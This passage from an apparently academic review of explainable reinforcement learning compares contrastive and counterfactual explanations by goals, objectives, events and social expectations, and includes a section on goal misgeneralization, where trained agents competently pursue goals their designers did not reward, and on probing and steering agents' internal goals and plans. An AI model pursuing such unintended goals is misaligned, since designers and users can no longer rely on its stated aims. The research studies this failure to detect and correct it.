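The levels fit some factors better than others. For example, a slip on the ice is an event, but it isn't social.

Arrows connect the factors. Expectations and perceptions affect the agent's disposition, which affects its goal. The goal leads to an action, which leads to an outcome. An event can produce an outcome directly, or it can change the agent's disposition and, through it, the goal, action and outcome.

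Most learning agents have one fixed goal and lack the middle of this chain, so Dazeley and colleagues also drew a simplified version that runs from perception to action to outcome. They placed most existing research there. In their view, users of such an agent usually know its goal already, and an agent that can't change its goal has no disposition or expectation to report.

The junction agent belongs in the simplified version as long as its preference weights are fixed. If a damaged wheel instead raised the agent's safety weight from 1 to 4, "right" would be worth $50 - 4 - 4 \times 2 = 38$, and the agent would go up. An explanation that cited only the ice and the steps would leave out how the damaged wheel changed the agent's disposition.

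A program that reported all five factors every time could overwhelm people, as reward bars and saliency maps together did in Anderson and colleagues' study. Dazeley and colleagues therefore propose a conversation that starts at the highest level and moves down until the user is satisfied. The program skips the higher levels if the question rests on a false assumption. For instance, a robot asked why it didn't catch the ball should first say that it never saw one.

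I doubt the highest level is the right place to start a contrastive explanation. Dazeley and colleagues choose it because it is the most general, but if the rules of the maze allow both routes, those rules don't explain why the agent took one rather than the other. It would make more sense to start with whichever factor distinguishes the two routes.

### Five causes and three things to explain

Gajcin and Dusparic began with the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation for classifiers, in which changing some variables while keeping the rest the same would have led to a different score. For a loan application, the variables are the entries on the form and the score is the decision.

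For a learning agent, they allow five kinds of variable: state features, goals, objectives, events and expectations. The outcome being explained can be a single action, a plan of several steps or a whole policy, so there are 15 kinds of explanation. The table shows the five kinds for a single action at the junction.

| Cause | The agent would have gone up if ... |
|---|---|
| Features | all four steps of the short route had crossed ice |
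| Goal | it had been trying to fetch a red key that lay along the upper route |
| Objective | its safety weight had been more than three times its time weight |
| Event | a fallen crate had blocked the short route |
| Expectation | a rule had told robots to keep off the ice |

Four icy steps would raise the expected penalty for slipping from 2 to 8 and lower the value of "right" to 38. Because the agent can't turn back, its first action determines its route, so the same answers apply to the plan.

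A question about the whole policy, such as why the agent doesn't avoid ice everywhere, may need a different answer. Suppose another junction in the maze has an icy tile that saves 20 steps, and the agent would avoid it only if its safety weight were more than ten times its time weight. A ratio above three explains the choice at the first junction, but an agent with a ratio of five would still cross the ice at the second.

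The cell that combines features with policies is harder to interpret. A policy already gives an action for every state, so changing the features puts the agent in a different state but doesn't change its policy. The cell applies only if the agent chooses among several policies, or if the features change before training.

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the other causes with cars:

- A taxi passenger wonders why the car is taking a longer route. The taxi is on its way to pick up someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver this passenger.
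- A car fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front. It would have slowed down, and avoided the collision, if it had preferred safety over speed.
- A car takes a detour because something has blocked the road. It would have taken the shorter route otherwise.

Comparing outcomes would help the taxi passenger less, because it could show that the chosen route passes another street first but not why the taxi goes there.

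The collision is less straightforward because, in the grid, the preference changes "in state $s$", so the car becomes cautious just before the crash. Most multi-objective agents have fixed weights, and a car that had always put safety first might never have driven so close to the vehicle in front. Gajcin and Dusparic treat the preference for an objective as the counterpart of disposition in the earlier framework, but a disposition is temporary by definition, and a designer's weights usually are not.

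### Social expectations

An expectation may be a written law, a business rule or an unwritten convention. Dazeley and colleagues mention staying out of the way of a doctor rushing through an emergency ward. A visitor who doesn't know this convention might think a hospital robot is faulty when it stops beside the wall with an urgent delivery.

Expectations also matter when something goes wrong. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a member of the public might have asked whether the car failed to recognize the person or believed it had the right of way. The first question is about perception and the second is about an expectation set by traffic law, and the car's predicted path would not answer either.

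In a learning agent, though, an expectation can be hard to tell from an objective. Suppose a designer enforces the rule against ice by subtracting 5 points for each icy tile. "Right" is now worth $50 - 4 - 2 - 5 = 39$, so the agent goes up. Citing the 5-point penalty would be faithful. Citing the rule would tell the user more, because the rule is the reason for the penalty, but the agent has no record of that reason. Dazeley and colleagues accept that an agent can explain itself this way only if it has a model of what people expect of it, and that reinforcement learning needs additional systems to provide that model.

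Gajcin and Dusparic also leave out the arrows between the factors and consider each factor separately, which causes a problem for expectations. If an agent responds to the rule by raising its safety weight from 1 to 4, the statement "it would have gone up if there had been a rule" ought to be true. But the definition keeps every other variable the same, including the safety weight, and with a weight of 1 the agent still goes right. A program has to let the weight change along with the rule to get the intended answer, so it needs the arrow from expectation to disposition.

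### What the claim gets right

Gajcin and Dusparic claim that contrastive methods "mostly focus on comparing state-based outcomes of decisions". They think explanations could also refer to goals, objectives and unexpected events, especially in tasks that involve several goals, several objectives or chance.

Their table of methods doesn't fully support this. It lists two contrastive works that compare outcomes, by van der Waa and colleagues and by Madumal and colleagues. Three others compare objectives: the reward decomposition of Juozapaitis and colleagues, the trade-offs of Sukkerd and colleagues, and the comparison of merging policies by Gajcin and colleagues.

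The count changes if we classify the works by what the user reads. The method for merging policies gives the user only a list of state features, so three of the five works then describe states, a narrow majority. Either way, methods for contrasting objectives already existed when the survey appeared. The claim is strongest for goals and events, which none of the five works contrasts.

Their claim about counterfactual methods is easier to defend. They found only two such methods for learning agents, by Olson and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues. Both produce an altered game screen on which the agent would act differently, so these methods can explain an action only by features of the state.

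### Judging a change that is not a change of features

A decision usually has many possible counterfactuals, and researchers need a way to choose among them. For classifiers, an early method by Wachter and colleagues looks for an altered input $x'$ that minimizes

$$L(x, x') = \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ is the desired result, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The squared term is small if the altered input gets the desired result, a property called validity. The distance $d$ is small if the altered input resembles the original, a property called proximity. Later methods added more properties, and Gajcin and Dusparic examine what happens to each when the change may involve a goal or an objective.

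Validity needs the least revision. It requires the agent to take the desired action, follow the desired plan or adopt the desired policy. Checking this may take a lot of computation, however. A program can check a changed feature by running the existing policy on the new state, but to check a changed goal, it needs a policy that accepts goals as inputs or has to train a new one.

Proximity has to take time into account. In a chess example, Gajcin and Dusparic used a method designed for classifiers to find a position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be best. The position it found looked much like the original, but no legal sequence of moves led there, so a player could not use it as advice. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest measuring how many steps separate two states, though finding the exact number would take too long in large environments. Where chance plays a part, the likelihood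 of reaching the second state also matters.

Actionability means that a person could make the suggested change. A developer of a loan system marks features such as country of birth as fixed. In a maze, the environment may fix some features, such as the position of the lock. Actionability also depends on who is asking. A developer can change a taxi's objectives but a passenger can't, so the explanation gives the passenger reassurance rather than advice.

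Realism is usually judged against training data. An altered loan application, for example, is realistic if it resembles real ones. A learning agent has no such fixed data set. One can record the states it visits, but if it always pursues goal A in a given state, the recordings contain no example of it pursuing goal B there, even if B would be sensible. Even changes to features can produce unrealistic results. Saulières shows a counterfactual screen from Olson and colleagues' method in which Ms. Pac-Man, the character the agent controls, has disappeared.

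### Is a new goal a bigger change than three new tiles?

Sparsity is the preference for changing as few things as possible. For classifiers, a program can measure it by counting the altered features. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a simple count doesn't work in reinforcement learning, because changing a goal may be harder or easier than changing a feature.

The agent would go up at the junction if we turned three more tiles into ice, gave it the red key as its goal, or raised its safety weight from 1 to 4. By a simple count, the new goal and the new weight are smaller changes than the new ice, because each alters one thing instead of three.

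Other measures rank them differently. If we count the decisions affected, the new goal is the largest change, because it could alter what the agent does all over the maze, while the ice affects only decisions about the short route. But an operator may be able to set a new goal with one command and have no way of making ice. Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge that how difficult a change is may depend on the user, and suggest asking people for feedback during the search.

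They also suggest starting from research by Gleave and colleagues on the similarity of reward functions. This is promising because a reward function can express both a goal and a set of preference weights, so a distance between reward functions could put "fetch the red key" and "care more about slips" on the same scale.

It can't just compare the numbers in the two functions, though. To make the agent go up, we could raise the slip penalty from 20 to just over 60 or lower the step penalty from 1 to just under a third. One number changes by 40 and the other by about 0.67, but both changes triple the slip penalty relative to the step penalty, so the two resulting agents would make the same choice between any two routes to the lock. A useful distance between the two resulting functions would therefore be close to zero. It would also be zero for a change that multiplied every reward by ten, since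 this affects no decision.

Even with a good measure of distance between reward functions, we would need a common unit to work out how many icy tiles equal one new goal. One candidate is the share of the agent's decisions that each change would alter, but this measures the effect on the agent, not the effort for the user.

### Still an argument

Neither paper tests the wider explanations on people. Böhm and Pfister's network describes how people explain human behavior, and applying it to machines assumes that people want the same causes from a machine. The reassured taxi passenger is a hypothetical example. Dazeley and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and colleagues in support of combining explanations, but that study did not involve changing goals, events or social rules.

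In the 2022 AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning*, Gajcin called including all possible causes "essential for achieving user understanding". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. A passenger who doesn't know the taxi's goal will plausibly misread its route, but this doesn't show that people benefit from hearing every cause. Researchers could test the narrower point by showing people the same detour with either the taxi's goal or its predicted route, and asking where the taxi will go next.

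Later publications still describe counterfactual explanations for learning agents as rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the research "relatively limited", and its method looks for alternative action sequences, not alternative goals. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) says researchers have applied such methods only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. This is slightly too strong, since Amitai and colleagues used a highway simulator, though that is also a simple environment.

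Saulières's broader survey covers papers up to 2024. Of 31 works that explain an action by its expected consequences, he classes 16 under future states, the most common kind of answer, and 10 under rewards. Not all of these works are contrastive, so the figures are not a direct test of Gajcin and Dusparic's claim. He also lists five methods that generate counterfactual states. His main categories do not include goals, events or expectations.

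He says the field needs comparisons between methods, better metrics, user interfaces and more user studies, but he doesn't list missing causes among those needs. Only 55 of 238 works had carried out user studies. So his survey doesn't confirm that researchers see the missing causes as a pressing gap, although it doesn't show that anyone has closed it either.

His categories resemble the three things to be explained in Gajcin and Dusparic's grid. He counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions, which are the closest equivalent of plans. The taxi's detour and the blocked road belong in the smallest group because the passenger is asking about a route.

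## Goals as the reason for an action

A taxi's goal can explain to a passenger why it is taking the long route only if a different goal would have put it on the short one. Dazeley and colleagues doubt that most learning agents have goals in the required sense. A model-free agent does not predict the outcome of its actions and connect that outcome with a goal, so in their view it has learned "a habit, rather than a goal". Developers can still tell users what the goal is, but if there is only one, explaining why the agent chose it is "relatively meaningless". Dazeley and colleagues conclude that goal explanations need agents with several goals to choose from.

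This condition is stronger than necessary. At the junction, mentioning the blue lock explains nothing to someone who already knows that the agent is trying to open it. But someone else may believe that the agent is trying to open a red lock on the upper route. For that person, "it is trying to open the blue lock" is a good answer to "why right rather than up?", even if the developers trained the agent only for the blue lock and it could never switch. The answer requires only that another goal would have made "up" the better choice. Dazeley and colleagues are right about the follow-up question, "why the blue lock rather than the red one?" An agent with a single goal has no reason to give, because its designer chose the goal.

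We can separately test whether the agent has only a habit by moving the blue lock to the upper route. An agent that merely connects this junction with "right" will still go right, while one that heads for the lock wherever it is will go up. We can't tell which kind it is by watching it in the original maze, because both kinds go right there.

### Searching for a goal that favors the foil

A goal-conditioned policy takes the state and the current goal as inputs. Its action value $Q(s,a,g)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy for goal $g$. The reward also depends on the goal, so opening the blue lock earns 50 points only while the blue lock is the goal.

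Gajcin and Dusparic ask for which alternative goal the agent would have chosen the foil. They give no algorithm, but in this notation we can write the search as

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g' \in \mathcal{G}} d(g, g') \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s, a_f, g') > Q(s, a, g') \ \text{ for every } a \neq a_f$$

Here $g$ is the agent's actual goal, $a_f$ is the foil, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of goals we consider, and $d$ measures how far apart two goals are.

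Suppose the agent at the junction also holds the key to a red lock, which is 3 steps away along the upper route. It could also reach that lock in 11 steps by taking the route over the ice, past the blue lock and on round the loop.

| Goal | Value of "right" | Value of "up" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue lock | 50 − 4 − 2 = 44 | 50 − 10 = 40 | Right |
| Red lock | 50 − 11 − 2 = 37 | 50 − 3 = 47 | Up |

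When the goal is the blue lock, "right" has a 4-point advantage. If the goal changes to the red lock and the maze, the chance of a slip and the preference weights stay the same, "up" has a 10-point advantage. The explanation is therefore that the agent went right because it was trying to open the blue lock, and would have gone up if it had been trying to open the red one.

An operator who can set the agent's goal can check this explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic report that psychologists distinguish counterfactual statements, about what would have happened, from prefactual ones, about what will happen if something changes. "If you give it the red lock as its goal, it will go up" is prefactual, and the operator can test it with one run.

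### Seven goals that would do

Any tile in the maze could be a goal, and many of them would change the choice. The two routes form a loop of 14 steps, so a tile $k$ steps along the upper route is $14-k$ steps away via the ice. If reaching that tile earned 50 points, "up" would be worth $50-k$ and "right" would be worth $50-(14-k)-2 = 34+k$. "Up" is worth more whenever $k$ is less than 8, which is true of seven tiles.

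If $d$ counts the steps between two goals, the search returns the tile 7 steps up rather than the red lock, because that tile is only 3 steps from the blue lock. The resulting explanation, "It would have gone up if it had been trying to reach an empty patch of floor near the blue lock", is true, but almost nobody would find it helpful. It is also fragile, since "up" beats "right" by only 43 to 41 and a small error in the learned values would reverse their order.

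Looking for the smallest change makes sense for a loan applicant, who has to make the change, but for goals it tends to find a borderline case. One remedy is to limit $\mathcal{G}$ to things people have names for, such as locks, though a developer then has to write the list. Another is to ignore the distance between goals and look for the goal that the questioner probably had in mind when expecting the foil. The red lock would then be the right answer for someone who had mistaken the agent's destination, however far it is from the blue lock.

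Many goals have no obvious distance between them. Steps can measure the distance between places, but a taxi's goals might be to deliver a passenger and to refuel. Gajcin and Dusparic note that goals are often discrete, and that most counterfactual methods for classifiers don't support categorical inputs. Many of those methods change a number slightly and check whether the result has moved in the right direction, but there are no intermediate values between delivering a passenger and refueling. A program could try every goal on a short list, but sequences of goals would be harder because even five errands can be done in 120 different orders.

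The remaining problem is a lack of data. Because the agent always pursues the blue lock at the junction, recordings of its behavior never show it going up or trying the red lock. A goal-conditioned network will still return a value for $Q(\text{junction}, \text{up}, \text{red})$, but that value is a guess if training never combined this junction with the red lock. If the network has no goal input, a developer must train a second policy for the red lock, and the explanation then depends on how a different agent behaves.

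Experience gathered for one goal can provide some of the missing information about another. An early, exploratory trip up to the blue lock passes the red lock after 3 steps, so it also shows how many steps it takes to reach the red lock. Dazeley and colleagues describe an agent by Karimpanal and Wilhelm that identifies "interesting states" and learns how to reach them while pursuing its main objective. They suggest using what it learns to explain which alternatives an action leads towards or away from. This can work only if the agent has tried the upper route.

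### Agents that keep their goals on record

The search is easier if the agent stores its goal separately from the rest of its decision-making. Hierarchical agents do this, because the high-level policy passes a subgoal to the low-level one. A program can read the subgoal, replace it with another and see whether the low-level policy then takes the foil. Dazeley and colleagues cite a hierarchical agent by Beyret and colleagues, who recognized that it could be used for explanation. They propose that a program trace the active goal through a tree of possible goals. A user who kept asking why could then learn that the agent went right to reach the blue lock, and that its goal in opening the lock was to get out of the maze. When Dazeley and colleagues wrote, they knew of no system that explained a learning agent's actions by its currently selected goal.

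With a hierarchy, the choice of subgoal still has to be explained. To explain why the high-level policy chose the blue lock rather than the red one, a program has to compare the values of those two subgoals, which again requires outcomes or reward components. If the agent learns its own subgoals during training, people may have no words for them.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents make the choice of goal explicit. Such an agent stores its beliefs as logical statements and applies rules to decide which goals to pursue. Jasinski's master's dissertation, *Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI* (2022), found no earlier contrastive method for explaining these decisions and developed one. The agent logs every change in its beliefs and goals, including each goal's progress through stages such as "active", "pursuable" and "executive". The agent acts on a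 goal at the executive stage.

Jasinski took the forms of the questions from Van Bouwel and Weber. A cleaning agent provides the examples:

- Two properties of one goal: why is mopping this square active instead of executive?
- Two goals: why is sweeping one square executive while mopping another is only active?
- Two times: why was replacing the mop not executive earlier, when it was later?

For each question, an algorithm finds the sets of conditions in the log that could explain the difference. Jasinski wanted these sets to contain as much information as the user needs and no more, a rule from philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. If the junction agent had been built this way, the log might record that it believed it held the blue key but not the red one. That belief would explain why it chose the blue lock, which comparing routes could not do.

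Before the algorithm could help a user, it would still need a way to choose one of the several possible explanations it returns and put it into words. Jasinski left both steps outside the scope of the work. The method also relies on the rules that a BDI agent uses to deliberate, which an ordinary learned policy does not have.

A planner receives its goal as an input and has a model of its environment, so a program can change the goal, rerun the planner and check whether the new plan begins with the foil. This doesn't require recordings of the alternative behavior. As with BDI agents, it works because someone specified the goal before the agent acted.

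### What an action makes possible later

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues' follow-up to their action influence models, does not use an explicit goal as input. It explains an action by its distal action, a later action that the current one makes possible.

The idea came from a study in which thirty participants watched an agent play StarCraft II and then, in eight rounds, predicted its next action and explained its behavior in their own words. The researchers sorted the 240 explanations by the concepts they contained. Participants mentioned actions and features of the game most often, followed by references to time, in which they described what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". Psychologists call this pattern, in which A enables B and B causes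 C, an opportunity chain.

To produce such explanations, the researchers trained two models on recordings of the agent. A small decision tree predicts the agent's action from the current state, and a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, predicts the distal action. A program combines their output with the causal graph from the earlier work.

The decision tree is meant to make the explanations more faithful, because it imitates the agent itself, while the equations in the earlier models describe the environment. It predicted the agent's actions better than the equations in all six test environments, by about 3 percentage points in StarCraft II and 11 for the walking robot. The counterfactuals can be odd, because the program moves a value just past the point where the tree's prediction changes. In the worked example, the agent would have built a barracks if it had owned 1.99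 instead of 3.

In another example, a user asks why the agent trained a marine rather than building a barracks. The answer is that the agent has fewer units than the optimal 18, that training a marine enables an attack, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. Both actions serve that goal, so again it doesn't explain why the agent chose one over the other. The attack might distinguish them, but the program doesn't check this, because it predicts the distal action only for what the agent did. A barracks would also eventually lead to more marines and an attack.

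The researchers tested the explanations on 90 people in three StarCraft II scenarios. Each person saw all three, each with a different type of explanation, and made four predictions per scenario. In the adversarial scenario, the agent fought an enemy, and in the rescue scenario, it brought back a missing unit. In the collaborative scenario, participants had to help the agent build a series of structures, so they were asked what they themselves should do next.

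| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% correct | 50% or 53% correct | 60% correct |
| Rescue | 62% correct | 71% correct | 80% correct |
| Collaborative | 46% correct | 50% correct | 81% correct |

The paper gives two different figures for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario. Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but they did significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario. People's ratings followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 42% gave distal explanations the top rating for helping them understand, compared with 19% for causal explanations. In the rescue scenario, there was no significant difference on any rating.

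The large gain came where people could help the agent only if they knew what it was preparing to do next. This supports explaining an action by what the agent intends to do later, at least when the explanation is for a partner. It is weaker evidence about explanations for onlookers. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from naming the later (distal) action, because the researchers also produced the rest of the answer differently for the two kinds of explanation.

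### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

All of these methods assume that the goal in the explanation is the one the agent pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption can fail even when the reward function is exactly what the designer intended. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

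In goal misgeneralization, a term that the researcher Rohin Shah proposed, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. If an agent rewarded for collecting a coin fails in this way, it is wrong to explain a jump in the training levels by saying that the agent was "trying to get the coin", even though the reward function and a perfect record of collected coins support that explanation.

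Their formal definition bears directly on the claim that model-free agents have only habits. It compares two accounts of a path $\tau$, one on which the agent pursues some reward and one on which it follows a policy with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

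The sums run over possible reward functions $R$ and possible goalless policies $d$ ("devices"), and each $\eta$ states how plausible these are in advance. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger, the path looks goal-directed. If the agent also earns little reward in the new environment, it has misgeneralized. Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small grid where any square could be the goal. Lower numbers mean a better fit:

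| Behavior in a changed maze | −log p, pursuing a goal | −log p, no goal | Probability that it pursues a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99% |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | over 99% |
| Gets stuck when the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 7% |

An agent that walks to the old location is as clearly goal-directed as one that finds the new location. So if we moved the blue lock and the agent still went right, we couldn't conclude that it was acting out of habit, because it might be trying to reach the tile where the lock used to be. Moving the agent's starting point as well would help to distinguish a habit from a goal, because an agent with a goal would find another way to that tile. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is practical only in small environments, because it sums over every goal the agent might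 have.

It can also be unclear how to describe a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way. "It is looking for the line" had therefore been a poor explanation even during training, although nothing the agent did then could have shown this. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in simpler 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends.

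In a further experiment, an agent had learned to collect keys as an end in itself. It needed the keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

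To find out which goal an agent has, we need situations in which the candidate goals call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts levels of the keys-and-chests game by whether they meet this condition. An agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but takes long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. The contrastive search also needs such situations, because a goal can explain why the agent chose the fact over the foil only where another goal would reverse that choice.

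More varied training makes an agent more likely to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the upper right corner, it kept using the location as a clue until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

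### When values and actions disagree

Each CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimated how good a situation was, and an actor, which chose actions and learned from the critic's estimates during training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. The estimates were highest when the agent was next to the final wall.

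They then let the agent pass through that wall. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it, but it kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had different goals, and neither goal was the coin.

Whether an explanation can rely on learned values, as the search with $Q(s,a,g)$ does, depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it picks the action with the highest $Q$, the values determine its choices, but if a separate actor chooses, the values may imply one goal while the agent pursues another. A program that explains an agent with a separate actor should therefore change the actor's goal input and observe what the actor does, rather than rely on the critic's values.

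### Goals inside a maze-solving network

Researchers have also looked for goals inside the agent's network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the cheese-seeking agents of Langosco and colleagues, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the upper right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

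The agent went for the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. A simple statistical model using three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. Its choice of goal therefore depends on the maze, so the explanation "it is looking for cheese" will be right in some mazes and wrong in others.

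Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the maze. To test whether these 11 channels affect the agent's choice, the researchers replaced the numbers in them with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the choice mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

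They could also redirect the agent by setting a single number in one channel to a high value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Like the contrastive search, this edit leaves the maze alone and changes something in the agent until it chooses the foil. But the change is closer to a false belief than to a new goal, because the agent behaves as if the cheese were somewhere else. The edits gave only partial control. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

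### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence against the habit argument comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that performs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Agents of this design play better when given extra time to compute, which looks like planning but could have other causes.

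Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They began with two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. An observer can know these facts only after the game. The researchers asked whether the network represents them beforehand.

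They recorded the network's activity over 3,000 games and trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict both facts for a square from the activity at the matching position in the network. A probe has only 160 parameters, so it can't compute much by itself. On new games, the probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets that usually amount to a plan for solving the level, though some plans have gaps.

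The plans also change as the agent computes. In one example, the agent starts with the obvious route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked. In another, it assigns a box to a different target. The agent builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues also altered the plans inside the network and found that this could steer the agent to form and carry out plans they had chosen.

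So at least one model-free agent predicts what its actions will lead to, contrary to what Dazeley and colleagues assumed about such agents. The result covers only one agent design in a game without randomness, and that design's repeated internal computation may make planning easier to learn. The result doesn't show that the CoinRun agents planned.

It does suggest how to check whether a stated goal is faithful. If a probe indicates that the agent is pushing a box left because it intends the box for a certain target, a researcher can write a different target into the plan and see whether the agent pushes another way. If it does, the intended target helped to produce the push. The researcher first has to guess which concepts the agent uses and train probes for them. Bush and colleagues could choose concepts with some confidence because in Sokoban, what happens to a square depends only on the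 squares next to it.

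## Chance and unexpected events as the reason for an action

The Sokoban agent can rely on its plans because nothing in the game happens by chance. A delivery robot has to cope with slipping wheels, closed roads and people who step into its way. Gajcin and Dusparic want explanations to cover such unexpected events, and connect the idea with safe reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can avoid danger and respond correctly to the unforeseen. But people use the word "event" for three different things:

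- a chance result of the agent's own action, such as a slip on the ice
- a change from outside, such as a crate that falls onto the short route whatever the agent does
- a surprise, meaning anything that the agent or the user did not expect

A Markov decision process doesn't distinguish a robot's slips from outside events such as falling crates, because its transition probabilities cover both. An agent can choose well without this distinction, but a user may want to know whether the robot or an outside event caused a problem.

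Whether an event is a surprise depends on whose expectations we mean. A slip surprises a visitor who can't see the ice. The trained agent's value estimates account for slips, but a particular run can still go better or worse than estimated. Just before the icy tile, the estimate already includes an average loss of 2 points from slipping. The agent therefore does 2 points better than expected if it crosses safely and 18 points worse if it slips. Researchers call this difference the prediction error. It averages zero over many runs, since $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 18 = 0$.

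### A blocked road and a road that might be blocked

In the survey's example of a car that avoids a blocked road, the blockage must already have been part of the state for the car to react to it. A program can check the explanation by removing the blockage from the state and recomputing the policy's action. This kind of event therefore works just like a feature. The difference is in the wording, because the user learns where the obstacle came from by reading "a crate has fallen onto the route" but not "tile 3 is occupied".

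An event that might happen can also be the reason for an action. Suppose crates sometimes fall onto the junction's short route after the agent has set off, and clearing one takes 20 extra steps. If this happens with probability $q$, "right" is worth $44 - 20q$, so the agent goes up once $q$ is above 0.2. A visitor would then see it take the long route although the short one looks clear. The agent does this because of the transition probabilities, even though no crate will fall in most runs.

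Such a reason is harder to check because $q$ is not part of the state, so nobody can show the agent a state with a lower $q$. A planner can compute a new policy for the changed probability, but a model-free agent acts as before until it has learned from new experience. The earlier statement that the agent would go up if the chance of a slip passed 30% is therefore true only of an agent that has trained on ice that slippery. If the ice became more slippery overnight, the current agent would still go right the next morning.

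Designers can reduce this problem by giving the agent a feature that predicts the event, such as the temperature of the floor. The agent can then respond to a change immediately, and a program can vary the feature to test the explanation. An event that the agent neither observed nor allowed for can explain why the run turned out as it did, but it can't be a reason for the agent's choice.

### The likeliest path has no slip

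A simulation that follows only the most likely path leaves out slips, so "right" appears to take 4 steps and "up" 10, with no accident on either. When the chance of slipping is 10%, this comparison still agrees with the agent's choice. When the chance is 40%, "right" is worth $50 - 4 - 8 = 38$ and the agent goes up, but the most likely path over the ice still contains no slip. The comparison then shows the agent taking six extra steps, but not the accident it is avoiding. This happens whenever the chance is between 30% and 50%.

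The omission gets worse as the route crosses more ice. If a route crosses ten icy tiles, each with a 10% chance of a slip, the most likely path still has no slips, even though the agent will slip at least once in 65% of runs.

Van der Waa and colleagues also allow a Markov chain instead of the most likely path. The chain keeps every possible next state and its probability. At the junction, it would show a 10% chance of a slip for "right" and none for "up". The route with ten icy tiles has 1,024 combinations of slips and safe crossings, so the program has to summarize them, for example as an average of one slip per run.

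An explanation can give the right probability and still misdescribe the agent. "It avoided the ice because that was too risky" suggests that the agent dislikes uncertainty, but an ordinary agent considers only how much the chance of a slip lowers its average return. Developers can instead train an agent to maximize its average return over the worst tenth of its runs. At the junction, with the usual 10% chance of a slip, that agent would compare 26 for the ice with 40 for going up, and it would go up because of the risk itself.

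### What would have happened in the same run

Someone who has just watched the agent slip may ask what would have happened if it had gone up. This question is about one particular run, so an average doesn't answer it. A structural causal model can, if it includes a noise variable $u$ that stands for everything that chance decides:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Once we fix $u_t$, the next state follows with certainty. The method for answering the question goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps:

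1. Infer the noise from what happened. Often this only narrows down its possible values.
2. Change the action and leave the noise alone.
3. Predict the result from the equation.

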